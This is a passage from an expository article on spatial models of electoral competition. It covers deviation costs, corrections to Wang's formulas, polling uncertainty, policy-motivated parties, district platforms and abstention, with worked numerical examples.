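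In models with other forces, a two-peaked electorate also does not by itself determine the parties' positions. *A computational model of spatial politics* (Campbell and Ackland, 2026) simulates two vote-seeking parties on a plane with a two-peaked electorate, and the parties still meet in the middle when everyone votes. In *Polarization, Abstention, and the Median Voter Theorem* (Jones, Sirianni and Fu, 2021), two candidates who face a symmetrical two-peaked electorate may converge on the median, stand between the peaks or stand beyond them, depending on how far apart the camps are and how spread out each one is.

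### Blends of two electorates

Wang also considers an electorate that is a mixture of two others, with a share 1 − λ of its density from one and λ from the other. This could describe a country with two regions, or one where a new kind of voter gradually replaces an old kind. Wang claims that each party's position in the mixture lies between its positions in the two original electorates.

The proof uses the function e(q), which contains the density only through h(z(q))/2. The positions that belong to each q depend only on the costs, so the e of a blend of two electorates is the weighted average of the two original e's. Let q₁ be the solution for the first electorate and q₂ the solution for the second, with q₁ smaller than q₂. At or below q₁, the second electorate's e is positive and the first's is at least zero, so their average is positive. At or above q₂, the first electorate's e is negative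 and the second's is at most zero, so their average is negative. The blend's e must therefore reach zero strictly between q₁ and q₂, and nowhere else. Since L's position rises with q and R's falls with it, both positions lie strictly between the original ones.

Wang's proof is by contradiction and assumes that the positions change continuously with λ. The argument above does not need this assumption, but it requires a unique solution for each of the two electorates.

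Any solution of the conditions is an equilibrium only if neither party would gain by leapfrogging the other. If both original medians lie between the parties' positions in whichever original electorate has the parties closer together, the blend's median also lies between the parties. Neither party can then gain by leapfrogging, provided each already has its best position on its own side.

The positions therefore move in only one direction as λ grows. At every stage the electorate is a blend of the previous one and the final one, so the parties never overshoot and turn back. Wang also states this consequence.

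The parties respond differently when an electorate slides along the scale than when another electorate gradually replaces it. If a normal electorate slides from a mean of −0.3 to a mean of 0.3, the parties move in from ∓0.42 to ∓0.37 as the mean reaches 0, then back out to ∓0.42. If the electorate centred at −0.3 is instead gradually replaced by the one centred at 0.3, the density at 0 stays at 0.666 and the parties stay at ∓0.42. The halfway blend also has a mean of 0 and a single peak, but it is wider than the electorate that slid to 0 and has fewer voters in the middle.

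### A rise in one party's costs

Suppose R's cost weight rises, perhaps because its activists have become less forgiving. R moves back toward its base, which shifts the cut point to the right. L's response depends on how the voter density changes there. If the density rises to the right, a step inward wins L more votes than before, so L moves further in. If the density falls, a step inward wins fewer votes, so L moves back toward its own base. L's move therefore has the same sign as h′(z).

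For a small proportional increase of ε in R's penalty, the changes are

L moves right by ε · h(z) · h′(z) / (8M)

R moves right by ε · h(z) · (D_L″ − h′(z)/4) / (2M)

The second expression is always positive because D_L″ exceeds h′/4 wherever L's payoff curves downward. In the next table, R's cost weight rises from 0.6 to 1.2 while L's stays at 0.6.

| Voters' mean | L and R before | L and R after | L's response |
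|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.42 and 0.42 | −0.44 and 0.57 | outward |
| 0 | −0.37 and 0.37 | −0.37 and 0.54 | almost none |
| 0.3 | −0.42 and 0.42 | −0.40 and 0.55 | inward |

In every row, R retreats at least five times as far as L moves in response. The change affects L only through the slope of the voter density, and a normal density with this spread is not steep enough to move L far.

### Errors in the published formulas

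Wang obtains the effects of small changes from a pair of linear equations, one for each party. M is the determinant of this system, the quantity by which one divides to solve it. Wang multiplies it out incorrectly and keeps only

(h′(z)/4)(D_L″ − D_R″)

so the term D_L″D_R″ is missing. Without that term the determinant is zero whenever the two cost curves have the same curvature, or whenever the density is flat at the cut point. The formulas would then divide by zero and the parties' responses would have no definite size. With a k of 0.6 for both parties the correct value is 1.44, and the responses in the tables above are quite modest.

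Because of this error, Wang wrongly concludes that a rise in R's cost moves L to the right if and only if D_L″ is larger than D_R″. The last row of the table above is a counterexample. As k_R rises from 0.6 to 1.2, L moves right even though its cost curve is never more curved than R's.

Wang's numerical check does not reveal the problem because its electorate peaks midway between the two bases. When k_R is the larger weight, the cut point is to the right of the peak, where the density slopes down, so L moves left. When k_L is larger, the reverse holds. Wang's rule therefore agrees with the correct one in this example.

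Wang's formula for a change in the electorate contains a separate mistake. Wang writes the new density as the old one plus a small multiple of an added density, which is positive where voters arrive and negative where they leave. The response should depend on the level of this added density at the cut point, but Wang uses its slope.

If voters leave the centre in equal numbers for both flanks, so that the loss is greatest at the cut point, both parties move outward, as they do when a single peak turns into two distant camps. The published formula would give no movement, because the slope of the added density is zero at the cut point.

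Wang divides these changes by the party's position to get elasticities. This measure would be doubtful even with the right formulas, because the zero point of a left–right scale is arbitrary. A party at 0.01 would have a very large elasticity, but moving the zero point farther away would make it small.

Most of the verbal conclusions still hold, but the rule about the rival's response and all the published magnitudes must be discarded. A party whose cost rises moves toward its base, and Wang's argument for this is valid because it takes the sign of the determinant from the curvature of the payoffs, before the faulty expansion. A change in the electorate moves the parties in opposite directions, and the published formulas give the correct ratio between the two moves because the same two errors appear in both and cancel. The blend result also holds.

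### When the parties do not know the electorate

Parties rely on noisy polls. Suppose first that both parties have the same information and the same beliefs about which electorates are possible. L's votes are the area under the voter density to the left of the cut point. This area is linear in the density, so L's expected votes are the area under the average density to the left of the cut point. The parties therefore act exactly as if the average of the possible electorates were the true one.

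Uncertainty about the voters' mean is therefore a kind of blending. If the parties think the mean is equally likely to be −0.3 or 0.3, they stand at ∓0.42, as they would in the halfway blend, compared with ∓0.37 for a known mean of 0. The uncertainty pushes them apart because it lowers the expected density of voters at the cut point. If the cut point is far out in a thin tail of the electorate, uncertainty raises the expected density there and brings the parties closer together.

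The averaging works only for parties that care about how many votes they get. Parties that care only about winning look instead at the probability that the median voter is on their side. According to *Private Polling in Elections* (Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani, 2003), two such candidates with the same beliefs still converge, at the point where the true median is equally likely to be to the left or the right.

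The analysis is harder when polls are private. Wang gives each party its own noisy estimate of the electorate and sets out the conditions for a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each party's rule for turning its poll into a position is a best response to the other party's rule. Wang then states that the parties can reach such an equilibrium even with no prior information about the electorate. The equations do not show this, because they use the probability of each electorate given a poll, which Bayes' theorem cannot supply without a prior. Wang also assumes that each possible electorate would have a unique equilibrium if both parties knew the electorate, but this does not establish that an equilibrium exists when the parties have different information.

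With a private poll, L chooses the position where its marginal cost equals half the density it expects at the cut point, given its own poll and what it thinks R will do. A poll that does not change this expectation has no effect on L's position. In the example where the mean is −0.3 or 0.3, the density at 0 is the same in both cases, so even a perfect poll, which would tell both parties who will win, would leave them at ∓0.42.

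Polls about how crowded the middle is do affect the parties' positions. Suppose the voter distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation that is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. Without polls, L stands at −0.35 and R at 0.35. Now suppose each party takes its own poll, which correctly identifies the standard deviation with a probability of 80%, and the two polls err independently. A party stands 0.31 from the centre if its poll indicates a crowded middle and 0.40 from it if its poll indicates a thin one. If L's poll indicates a crowded middle and R's a thin one, L stands at −0.31 and R at 0.40, both to the right of their positions without polls. The rule that a change in the electorate moves the parties in opposite directions therefore depends on both parties having the same information.

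When candidates care only about winning, private polls have a more drastic effect and end convergence altogether. *Electoral Competition with Privately-Informed Candidates* shows that there is at most one pure-strategy equilibrium. In it, each candidate takes the position that the median voter is equally likely to be to the left or right of, calculated as if the rival's poll had given the same result.

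Two candidates with the same poll reading would take the same position. If that position were not the median implied by both polls, one of them could move slightly toward that median and beat a rival with the same reading more than half of the time. Its chances against a rival with a different reading would hardly change. Two polls that agree are stronger evidence than one, so each candidate takes a more extreme position than its own poll alone would justify.

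*Private polling in elections and voter welfare* (Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani, 2009) gives an example that shows the size of this effect. The median voter starts at −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and then drifts by a random amount before election day. If each poll is right 70% of the time and the polls err independently, a candidate whose poll reads 1 expects the median to be at 0.55 but takes a position at 0.87.

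If the polls are right only 60% of the time, the pure-strategy equilibrium disappears. A candidate with a reading of 1 thinks the rival probably has a more moderate reading, so it wants to move toward the center to compete. In the mixed-strategy equilibrium, it chooses at random between 0 and about 0.72. Its average position is 0.64, still well beyond the 0.4 implied by its poll.

Bernhardt and colleagues prove, under fairly mild conditions, that more accurate polls lead these candidates to take more extreme positions. When polls tend to err together, as public polls do, candidates with moderate poll results move closer to the centre, because a second poll that repeats the first adds little evidence. Neither result carries over directly to Wang's parties. These candidates overshoot because they would otherwise tie at the same point, and parties do not meet there when the deviation cost keeps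 them apart.

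## Parties that care about policy and candidates tied to a platform

Wang's model takes the deviation cost as given. Two other kinds of model derive a cost from what politicians want. In the first, policy-motivated parties care which policy the winner carries out, so they value a victory on a moderate platform less. In the second, local candidates incur a cost when they depart from their national party's platform, and the party considers these costs when choosing the platform. Both lead to different conclusions from Wang's about how positions respond to voters and to costs.

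### Convergence when the median is known

As explained earlier, if the median voter's position is known and two policy-motivated parties prefer policies on opposite sides of it, both parties adopt the median position in equilibrium. Osborne (1995), in *Spatial Models of Political Competition Under Plurality Rule*, shows that no other pair of positions is an equilibrium.

Suppose the median is 0, L's ideal point is −0.7, and the parties tie with L at −0.3 and R at 0.3. Each party's loss is the distance between its ideal point and the winner's policy, so L faces an even chance of a loss of 0.4 or a loss of 1, which averages 0.7. If L moves to −0.29, it gives up 0.01 in policy but wins for certain, and its loss falls to 0.41. R has the same opportunity, so the pair is unstable. If instead one party is winning from a position away from the median, either the loser can beat it by moving to the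 median, or the winner can move slightly closer to its own ideal point and still win.

The result requires the parties' ideal points to be on opposite sides of the median. If both are to the left, any shared position between the more moderate ideal point and the median is an equilibrium. A party that moved further left would lose, and one that moved right would win with a policy that both parties like less.

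### What uncertainty changes

In this example, a tiny concession turns an even chance of winning into a certainty. When the parties are unsure where the median voter is, a tiny concession improves the chance only slightly, so a party has to weigh that gain against winning with a policy it likes less.

Wittman (1983), in *Candidate Motivation*, modelled candidates who care about policy as well as winning, and found that this model fitted the results of recent studies better than one in which candidates only want to win. Calvert (1985) showed that small departures from certainty and from pure office-seeking move the candidates only slightly apart. In Roemer's *Political-economic equilibrium when parties represent constituents* (1997), two parties that represent different groups of citizens compete over a tax rate, knowing what the population wants but not who will vote. Roemer concluded that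 the parties propose different policies only if they both represent constituents and face uncertainty.

Osborne's proof that uncertainty separates policy-motivated parties starts with both at the same point. At least one would prefer a policy to one side of it. If that party moves that way, it has some chance of winning and getting a policy it prefers, and if it loses, the outcome is the same as before. The proof needs a qualification that Osborne omits. If both ideal points lie to the left of every possible median, a party that moves left never wins, and the two can share a position just as they can when the median is known.

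An example shows the trade-off for parties that also value office. Suppose the median voter is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.3 and 0.3. L's ideal point is −0.7 and R's is 0.7, and each party values office in itself as much as a policy improvement of 0.2. R stands at 0.2. In the table, the gain from winning is L's payoff if it wins minus its payoff if R wins.

| L's position | Chance of winning | Gain from winning | Chance × gain |
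|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 (its ideal point) | 8% | 1.10 | 0.092 |
| −0.4 | 33% | 0.80 | 0.267 |
| −0.2 | 50% | 0.60 | 0.300 |
| 0 | 67% | 0.40 | 0.267 |
| Just to the left of R | 83% | 0.20 | 0.167 |
| Just to the right of R | 17% | 0.20 | 0.033 |

L does best at −0.2. It would win more often if it moved closer to R, but it would gain less from winning. R's problem is symmetric, so −0.2 and 0.2 form an equilibrium.

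### The positions in closed form

Drouvelis, Saporiti and Vriend (2014), in *Political motivations and electoral competition*, solve this game for any degree of uncertainty and any value of office. The median voter is equally likely to be anywhere between μ − w and μ + w, where μ is the expected median and w measures uncertainty about the median. The office rents r_L and r_R are how much the left and right parties value winning itself, in units of policy distance. A party's loss from a policy is proportional to the policy's distance from the party's ideal point.

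With P as L's chance of winning, its expected payoff is

U_L = P · (r_L − |x_L − b_L|) − (1 − P) · |x_R − b_L|

When L stands between its ideal point and R, this becomes

U_L = P · (x_R − x_L + r_L) − (x_R − b_L)

The last term does not depend on what L does, so L maximizes its chance of winning times the sum of the gap and the office rent, which is the product in the table.

L wins if the median voter is to the left of the cut point z = (x_L + x_R)/2, so

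P = (z − μ + w) / (2w)

If L takes a small step of length s inward, the cut point moves by s/2 and P rises by s/(4w). This is worth s/(4w) times the gain from winning. The step also makes victory worse by s, but L suffers this only if it wins, so the expected cost is s · P. At L's best position the two are equal:

(x_R − x_L + r_L) / (4w) = (x_L + x_R − 2μ + 2w) / (4w)

R's position appears on both sides and cancels. Solving for x_L, and doing the same for R, gives

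x_L = μ − w + r_L/2

x_R = μ + w − r_R/2

If the parties place no value on holding office, they stand at the two ends of the interval in which the median may lie. An office rent moves a party inward by half the rent and does not affect the other party's position. The gap between the parties is therefore 2w − (r_L + r_R)/2, where w is half the width of the interval and r_L and r_R are the left and right parties' office rents. Any increase in w widens the gap by twice as much.

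The parties gain nothing from the distance between them when their rents are equal. In the example, L's expected payoff is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6, the same as if both stood at 0. Each party wins half of the time, and because losses are linear, both are indifferent between an even chance of a policy at −0.2 or 0.2 and a guaranteed policy of 0.

### Why the ideal points drop out, and when they return

The formulas do not contain b_L or b_R, so a party with an ideal point at −0.5 takes the same position as one with an ideal point at −0.9. With linear losses, how much L prefers its own policy to R's depends only on the distance between the two, and one step inward adds the same loss wherever the ideal point is.

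If uncertainty is very large, the parties again choose their ideal points. With r_L = 0.2 and b_L = −0.7, the formula would place L beyond its own ideal point once w exceeds 0.8. L instead stays at −0.7, where it wins more often with a policy it likes better. Drouvelis and colleagues set such cases aside.

They also return if losses are curved. Suppose a party's loss is the square of the distance from its ideal point, office has no value, and the ideal points are at equal distances b on either side of μ. The same reasoning as before then puts each party at a distance of

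wb / (w + b)

from μ. With w = 0.3, this is 0.17 for b = 0.4, 0.21 for b = 0.7 and 0.23 for b = 1. Linear losses would give 0.30 in all three cases. More extreme parties now take more extreme positions, although an increase in b from 0.4 to 1 moves them by only 0.06. The parties are also closer together than with linear losses. Defeat by a distant opponent hurts much more than the first few steps away from one's own ideal point, so each party gives up more policy to improve its chances. Drouvelis and colleagues make the same point about candidates who dislike risk.

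### Four kinds of equilibrium

The closed form applies only when the parties take different positions and neither wants to jump past the other. Whether it applies depends on how the interval's width, 2w, compares with the two rents.

Both parties stand at μ if and only if each party's rent r is at least 2w. If a party moves a small distance s from μ toward the policy it prefers, its chance of winning falls by s/(4w), so it loses r · s/(4w) in expected rent. It also gains about s/2 in expected policy, because the policy it carries out improves by s and it wins about half the time. It stays at μ if r/(4w) is at least 1/2. The parties therefore still converge under a little uncertainty, as long as both value office.

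If both rents are below 2w, the parties stand on opposite sides of μ, as in the first example. When the rents are equal, there are no other possibilities.

When the two parties' rents are unequal, one can be above 2w and the other below it. Suppose L cares more about office, with r_L = 0.8 and r_R = 0.2. The table shows the equilibrium as uncertainty grows, with μ = 0 and ideal points at −0.7 for L and 0.7 for R.

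| w | L | R | L's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.20 | random, between 0.01 and 0.10 | random, same range | varies |
| 0.30 | random, between 0.03 and 0.10 | random, same range or exactly 0.20 | varies |
| 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 70% |
| 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 63% |

At w = 0.38, both parties are to the right of the expected median. L wants office so much that it follows R onto R's own side. Such one-sided equilibria exist if and only if

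(r_L − r_R)/2 + √(r_L · r_R) ≤ 2w < r_L

In the example, w must be at least 0.35 and less than 0.4. Drouvelis and colleagues suggest that something similar happened in Britain in 1997, with both Labour and the Conservatives on the centre-right.

For w between 0.1 and 0.35, there is no pure-strategy equilibrium, again because of leapfrogging. At w = 0.3, the formulas put L at 0.10 and R at 0.20. R then wins 25% of the time and gains 0.30 from winning, so its expected gain is 0.075. If R jumps to just left of L, its gain from winning falls to its rent of 0.20, but it wins 67% of the time, and its expected gain rises to 0.133. At w = 0.38, the same jump would lower R's expected gain from 0.139 to 0.105, because the parties are further apart and R would give up too much on policy.

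Wang's model fails in similar circumstances, when the median is not between the two parties. The more policy-minded party then jumps to L's platform, or slightly to the left of it, because it would rather hold office there than lose three times out of four.

In the mixed-strategy equilibrium, both parties choose positions at random on R's side of the median. R must be unpredictable because L would otherwise take a position slightly closer to the median than R's. The policy therefore tends to fall on the side of the party that cares more about policy. In the pure-strategy equilibria where the parties take different positions, the party that cares more about office wins more often.

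Drouvelis and colleagues prove that there is at most one pure-strategy equilibrium, and they tested the four cases in a laboratory experiment. The results are specific to a line. *Electoral Competition with Policy-Motivated Candidates* (Duggan and Fey, 2004) shows that with three or more policy dimensions, an equilibrium usually does not exist when voters are predictable, and that adding a little uncertainty and a small value of office does not restore it. Even on a line, an equilibrium may not exist under other beliefs about the median, so *Electoral competition* (Osborne, 2025) states only that the positions differ if there is an equilibrium.

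### Parties that follow the median

If μ rises by 0.1, both positions in the closed form rise by 0.1. In the first example, L moves from −0.2 to −0.1 and R from 0.2 to 0.3. In Wang's model, by contrast, the parties move in opposite directions when opinion shifts and the bases do not.

The difference arises because a policy-motivated party suffers from its concessions only if it wins and has to carry them out. When μ rises to 0.1, L's chance of winning drops from 50% to 33% before either party moves. A step inward still raises that chance by as much as before, but L is now less likely to have to carry out the policy it has conceded. Its expected loss from conceding is therefore smaller, and it moves right. R's chance has risen to 67%, so its expected loss from conceding is larger, and it takes back some of its concessions by moving right as well. In Wang's model, parties bear the full penalty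 even when they lose, so falling behind does not reduce a party's expected penalty for moderating.

Curved losses weaken the effect but do not reverse it. With squared losses, no office rents, w = 0.3 and ideal points at ∓0.7, the parties start at ∓0.21. If μ rises by 0.1, L moves to −0.12 and R to 0.29, so each moves a little over 0.08 to the right.

The two models also differ in how parties respond when their bases shift. In Wang's model a party always follows its own base. Policy-motivated parties ignore a shift in their ideal points if their losses are linear, and respond only partly if their losses are squared. Telling the models apart in practice would require cases in which public opinion moved and the parties' activists did not, or the reverse.

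Third, Wang's parties usually move apart when voters leave the centre, whereas policy-motivated parties that know where the median voter is both adopt that position, even if the electorate consists of two distant camps. They diverge only when they are uncertain where the median is.

The spread of voters can still matter indirectly, because it affects how precisely the parties can locate the median. Suppose the parties may misjudge the share of voters to the left of any point by up to 5 percentage points. In a normal electorate with a standard deviation of 0.5, the median then lies within about 0.06 of its expected position. If voters instead form two camps centred on −0.5 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.25, the median may be as far as 0.18 away. Few voters are in the middle, so a small error in the share shifts the median a long way. A divided electorate can therefore separate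 policy-motivated parties, but only if the parties are unsure how people will vote.

### National platforms and local candidates

In *Party platforms in electoral competition with heterogeneous constituencies* (Eyster and Kittsteiner, 2007), a party's base is the national platform it chooses, rather than a fixed ideological point. Local candidates face a penalty for departing from that platform. For example, they may have to buy advertising to tell voters about their different position, or make promises to the interest groups that pay for the advertising.

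The game has two stages. In the first, L and R choose national platforms on a scale from 0 to 1. In the second, each party's candidate in each district chooses a local position, and the candidate closer to the district's median voter wins. District medians are spread evenly over the scale. Win or lose, a candidate loses utility equal to the distance between the local position and the national platform. A seat is worth 2V, so a candidate would move at most 2V from the platform for a certain victory. When V rises, the penalty for leaving the platform becomes smaller relative to the value of a seat.

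One solves the second stage first, with the platforms given. What happens in a district depends on how far its median is from each platform:

- If both distances are less than V, both candidates adopt the district median and tie. An even chance of a seat is worth V, which covers the cost for both.
- If the more distant candidate would have to move by 2V or more just to match the nearer one, both stay on their platforms. The nearer candidate wins at no cost.
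- Otherwise, apart from borderline cases, the candidates choose at random. The more distant one can expect no net gain, and the nearer one wins more often than not.

For example, let V be 0.1 and the platforms 0.4 and 0.6. In a district with its median at 0.55, L's candidate is 0.15 away and R's is 0.05 away. Each candidate stays on the platform half of the time and moves to 0.55 otherwise. If L's candidate moves, the expected prize is 0.15, which equals the cost of moving. R's candidate wins about 63% of the time and expects a net gain of 0.1. In a district with its median at 0.3, L's candidate wins without leaving the platform, because getting as close would cost R's candidate the full value of the seat.

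In the first stage, each party maximizes the average payoff of its candidates, so it considers both how many seats it wins and the cost of winning them. If both platforms are at 0.5, neither party has an advantage in any district. With V = 0.1, in districts whose median is within 0.1 of the centre, candidates move to the median and split the seats. Elsewhere, they compete away the whole value of the seat. Each party's average payoff is 0.01. If L moves its platform to 0.3, its expected share of the seats falls from half to 40%, but its candidates win every district to the left of 0.3 at no cost, and its payoff rises to 0.07. L gains from distance in much the same way as shops that compete on price.

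### Cheaper departures push the platforms apart, then bring them together

Eyster and Kittsteiner find the equilibrium platforms for every value of V. When V is below 1/6, the platforms are always 2V apart, but their midpoint need not be 0.5. When V is between 1/6 and 1/2, the platforms are 3/8 − V/4 and 5/8 + V/4. When V is above 1/2, both are at the centre. The table gives the symmetrical pair for the smaller values of V.

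| V | L's platform | R's platform | Gap | Where candidates leave their platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 | districts between the platforms |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | districts between the platforms |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 | practically everywhere |
| 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.48 | practically everywhere |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | practically everywhere |

When V is low, candidates face a heavy penalty for departing from their party's platform, so a small gap between the platforms is enough to keep a rival's candidates out of a party's safe districts. As V rises and the penalty shrinks, candidates will move further from their platform, so the platforms have to be further apart to keep those districts safe. A gap of more than 2V would not make the safe districts any safer and would make the districts in the middle harder to win.

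Above V = 1/6, keeping the full distance of 2V is no longer worthwhile, because there are fewer safe districts at the edges and being close to the contested ones matters more. The platforms continue to move apart as V rises, but only a quarter as fast. They still move apart because the districts a party is more likely than not to win now lie further from the centre, and a platform near them saves its candidates money.

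The gap disappears abruptly once V exceeds 1/2. No district median is more than 1/2 away from a platform at the centre, so every candidate is willing to move all the way to their district's median, and neither party can soften the competition by moving its platform. Each party can then only reduce its candidates' costs, which it does by choosing the centre, the point with the smallest average distance to the district medians.

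In Wang's model, where the bases are fixed, a lower cost weight brings the parties together. Here the parties choose their bases, which are the platforms their candidates start from, and over a wide range a lower cost moves these platforms apart. The candidates still become more willing to adapt to their districts.

The result depends on what the party wants. If the candidates chose the platform by majority vote, each would want it at the median of their own district, and both parties would end up at the centre. The result depends less on who bears the cost. If only winners bore it, the platforms would be at 1/2 − V and 1/2 + V for V up to 1/4, and at the centre for larger V. For small V, the gap also remains 2V when district medians cluster symmetrically around the centre instead of being evenly spread. When they cluster slightly and V is larger, the platforms move closer together because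 there are fewer distant districts to make safe.

Eyster and Kittsteiner point out that the same mathematics describes a single election with an unknown median, where uncertainty about that median replaces the spread of medians across districts. Two candidates take initial positions, learn during the campaign where the median voter stands, and then incur a penalty if they move. Each candidate bets that the median will be near their initial position, and one may give up the race once the true median is known.

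### Candidates whose true position is hidden

The models so far assume that winners carry out the policies they announced. If they were free to do otherwise, voters would ignore the announcements and expect each party to carry out its favourite policy, so announcing a more moderate one would gain it no votes. Osborne credits this observation to a 1988 paper by Alberto Alesina.

Banks (1990), in *A Model of Electoral Competition with Incomplete Information*, studies a case between these extremes. Voters do not know what either candidate would do in office and try to infer it from the announcements. A winner who announced something other than their true position bears a cost that grows with the difference, while a loser bears none. Each candidate's true position thus acts as a base that voters cannot see.

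If the cost rises fast enough, candidates with extreme positions reveal them, because pretending to be moderate would cost them too much if they won. Candidates close to the median all announce the median, so voters cannot tell them apart. Osborne notes that when both candidates are moderates, each wins half of the time, so half of these elections go to the candidate a majority would have rejected if it had known both true positions.

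## When the penalty comes from base voters who stay home

When a party moves away from its base and some of its supporters stop voting, the lost votes act as a penalty for moving, even if the party's payoff doesn't include one. The size of the penalty depends on why the supporters stay home and how close they already were to doing so.

### Alienation and indifference

A voter abstains out of alienation when even the nearer party is too far away, and out of indifference when the parties are too alike for the result to matter. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1, with L at 0.2 and R at 0.8. If L moves to 0.4, a voter at 0 has more reason to abstain on both counts, because L is further away and the difference between the voter's distances to the two parties has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4. If R moves to 0.6 instead, the difference also falls to 0.4, but L is as close as before, so the move can keep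 the voter at home only through indifference.

Alienation alone can reproduce an additive penalty for deviation like Wang's. In *May increased partisanship lead to convergence of parties' policy platforms?*, Blumkin and Grossmann (2009) give each party a group of partisans at its own end of the scale who never vote for the other party but abstain if their own party moves too far away. If L has n partisans and a share A(d) of them abstains when L is at distance d from them, L loses n · A(d) votes wherever R stands. With A(d) = d², this is the quadratic penalty D = k(x − b)², where k is the number of partisans relative to other voters. Unlike Wang's penalty, this one is capped, because a party cannot lose more partisans than it has.

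Abstention from indifference does not fit this form, because the votes L loses by moving depend on the gap between the parties, and therefore on R's position as well as L's.

### Votes gained in the middle and lost on the flank

Guy Wolf and Reshef Meir analyse indifference in *Costly Voting in the Hotelling-Downs Model*. Each voter has a private cost of voting and turns out if it is no larger than the nearer party's advantage, which is how much closer that party is than the other. Costs are unrelated to political views, and each party maximizes its own votes. A party's base is its flank, the voters on the side away from its opponent, so the base has no fixed position.

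With L at 0.3 and R at 0.8, every voter on L's flank has an advantage of 0.5, equal to the gap between the parties. Between L and the cut point at 0.55, the advantage falls steadily to zero. If voters and costs are both evenly spread from 0 to 1, half the voters on L's flank turn out, which gives L 15% of the electorate. The voters between L and the cut point add another 6.25%.

Let g be the gap, F(x) the share of voters to the left of x, and C(t) the share of people whose voting cost is at most t. Suppose L takes a small step of length s toward R. The advantage falls by s for everyone on L's flank, and those who were only just willing to vote stay home. L loses about s · C′(g) · F(x_L) votes. Between L and the cut point, the advantage rises by s, and some people who had abstained now vote for L. A few voters also pass from the middle to the flank as L moves past them, but their advantage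 is g on either side of the boundary, so their crossing changes nothing. At L's best position, the loss equals the gain:

C′(g) · F(x_L) = (area under C′(advantage) · F′ from x_L to z)

R's condition is the mirror image. In Wang's model, a party that moves inward takes voters from its opponent at the cut point. Here almost nobody at the cut point votes, and when L moves inward it gains people on its own side who had been abstaining.

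Wolf and Meir assume that people vote as if their own vote decided the election. This assumption matters because in an older model by Ledyard, voters instead discount the difference between the parties by the chance that their vote is decisive, and as a result both parties choose the same platform and nobody votes.

### Half of the electorate between the parties

When costs are evenly spread, C′ is 1 and the condition only compares numbers of voters. L's flank must hold as many voters as the stretch between L and the cut point:

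F(x_L) = F(z)/2

1 − F(x_R) = (1 − F(z))/2

On each side of the cut point, therefore, half of the voters are between the party and the cut point, and the other half are further out. This puts exactly half of the electorate between the two parties, whatever the voter distribution.

If voters are also evenly spread, L's best response is to stand at a third of R's position, and R's best response is to stand a third as far from the right end as L does. Both conditions hold only when L is at 1/4 and R is at 3/4, or −0.5 and 0.5 on the scale from −1 to 1. The table shows L's votes as a share of the electorate when R is at 0.75.

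| L's position | Votes from the flank | Votes from the middle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| 0.15 | 9.0% | 9.0% | 18.0% |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 6.3% | 18.8% |
| 0.35 | 14.0% | 4.0% | 18.0% |
| 0.50 (the median) | 12.5% | 1.6% | 14.1% |
| 0.70 | 3.5% | 0.1% | 3.6% |

In equilibrium, 37.5% of the electorate votes. L has no reason to leapfrog R, since nobody has a reason to vote when the parties are right next to each other, and the best position to the right of R would win L only 2.1%. Payoffs change continuously as one party passes the other, so Glicksberg's theorem guarantees at least a mixed-strategy equilibrium. Wolf and Meir conjecture that a pure-strategy equilibrium always exists too, but have proved it only for certain classes of voters and costs.

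One such class is symmetric electorates whose density is at most four times as high at its peak as at its lowest point. With evenly spread costs, the parties are in equilibrium at the quartiles, with a quarter of the voters beyond each of them. A more polarized electorate then has more polarized parties. Wolf and Meir compare two electorates whose highest density is three times their lowest. The gap between the parties is about 0.36 when voters crowd around the centre and about 0.64 when they crowd at the two ends.

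If all voters move right by 0.1, both parties also move right by 0.1, as long as the ends of the scale do not limit the shift. The parties move together because the base moves with the voters, whereas in Wang's model they would move in opposite directions. Voters who become more extreme without passing a party do not affect the conditions, which depend only on how many people are on each side of x_L, z and x_R.

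In a lopsided electorate, the parties' equilibrium positions are no longer at the quartiles, but half of the voters are still between the two parties. For one electorate bunched toward the left, Wolf and Meir find an equilibrium with L at 0.15 and R at 0.41, where 29% of voters are to the left of L and 21% are to the right of R.

Even a symmetric electorate can have lopsided equilibria. When the electorate has a dense block of voters in the middle, the parties can be in equilibrium at 0.35 and 0.65, where each gets votes from 10.6% of the electorate. They can also be in equilibrium at 0.19 and 0.56, where L gets 7.5% and R gets 21.2%, or at the mirror image of those positions. Wang's model has at most one pure-strategy equilibrium with the parties apart, but the proof relies on a fixed total vote. Here turnout depends on the platforms, so one party can gain votes without the other losing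 the same number.

The conditions are also not sufficient for an equilibrium. In an electorate with four clusters of voters, Wolf and Meir find three pairs of positions that satisfy them, but only two are equilibria. In the third, R can raise its votes from 13.5% to 13.7% of the electorate by moving to another cluster.

### Responsive turnout and low turnout

When voters are evenly spread but costs follow some other distribution, the balance reduces to one equation. If L moves outward by s, the (1 − g)/2 voters on its flank supply s · C′(g) · (1 − g)/2 extra votes, and L loses s · C(g)/2 votes in the middle. Setting these equal gives

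C′(g)/C(g) = 1/(1 − g)

The left side is the reverse hazard rate of the cost distribution. It measures how much turnout rises, in proportion to its current level, when the advantage increases slightly. Suppose 40% of people vote when the advantage is 0.5, and another 0.4% of people would vote if it were 0.505. Turnout would rise by a hundredth of its current level for an increase of 0.005, so the rate is 0.01/0.005 = 2. The right side is also 2 when the gap is 0.5, so this gap satisfies the condition.

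When many of the base voters who turn out are close to staying home, the party has good reason to move away from the center. Some of them would stop voting if it moved toward the center, and others would start voting if it moved away. If almost everyone on the flank votes regardless, the party can compete for the middle without losing their votes.

Because only this ratio matters, the level of turnout has no effect of its own. If half of the electorate never votes, whatever the platforms are, C and C′ both halve and their ratio stays the same. The next table assumes that voters are evenly spread.

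| Share with a cost of at most t | Gap | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| √t | 0.33 | 51% |
| t | 0.50 | 37.5% |
| t² | 0.67 | 25% |
| t/2 | 0.50 | 19% |
| t(2 − t)/2 | 0.42 | 27% |

In the first three rows, a wider gap goes with lower turnout. The fourth row has the same gap as the second but half the turnout. In the last row, half of the people never vote and most of the others have low costs. Turnout is lower than in the second row, yet the parties are closer together because the remaining voters are more committed.

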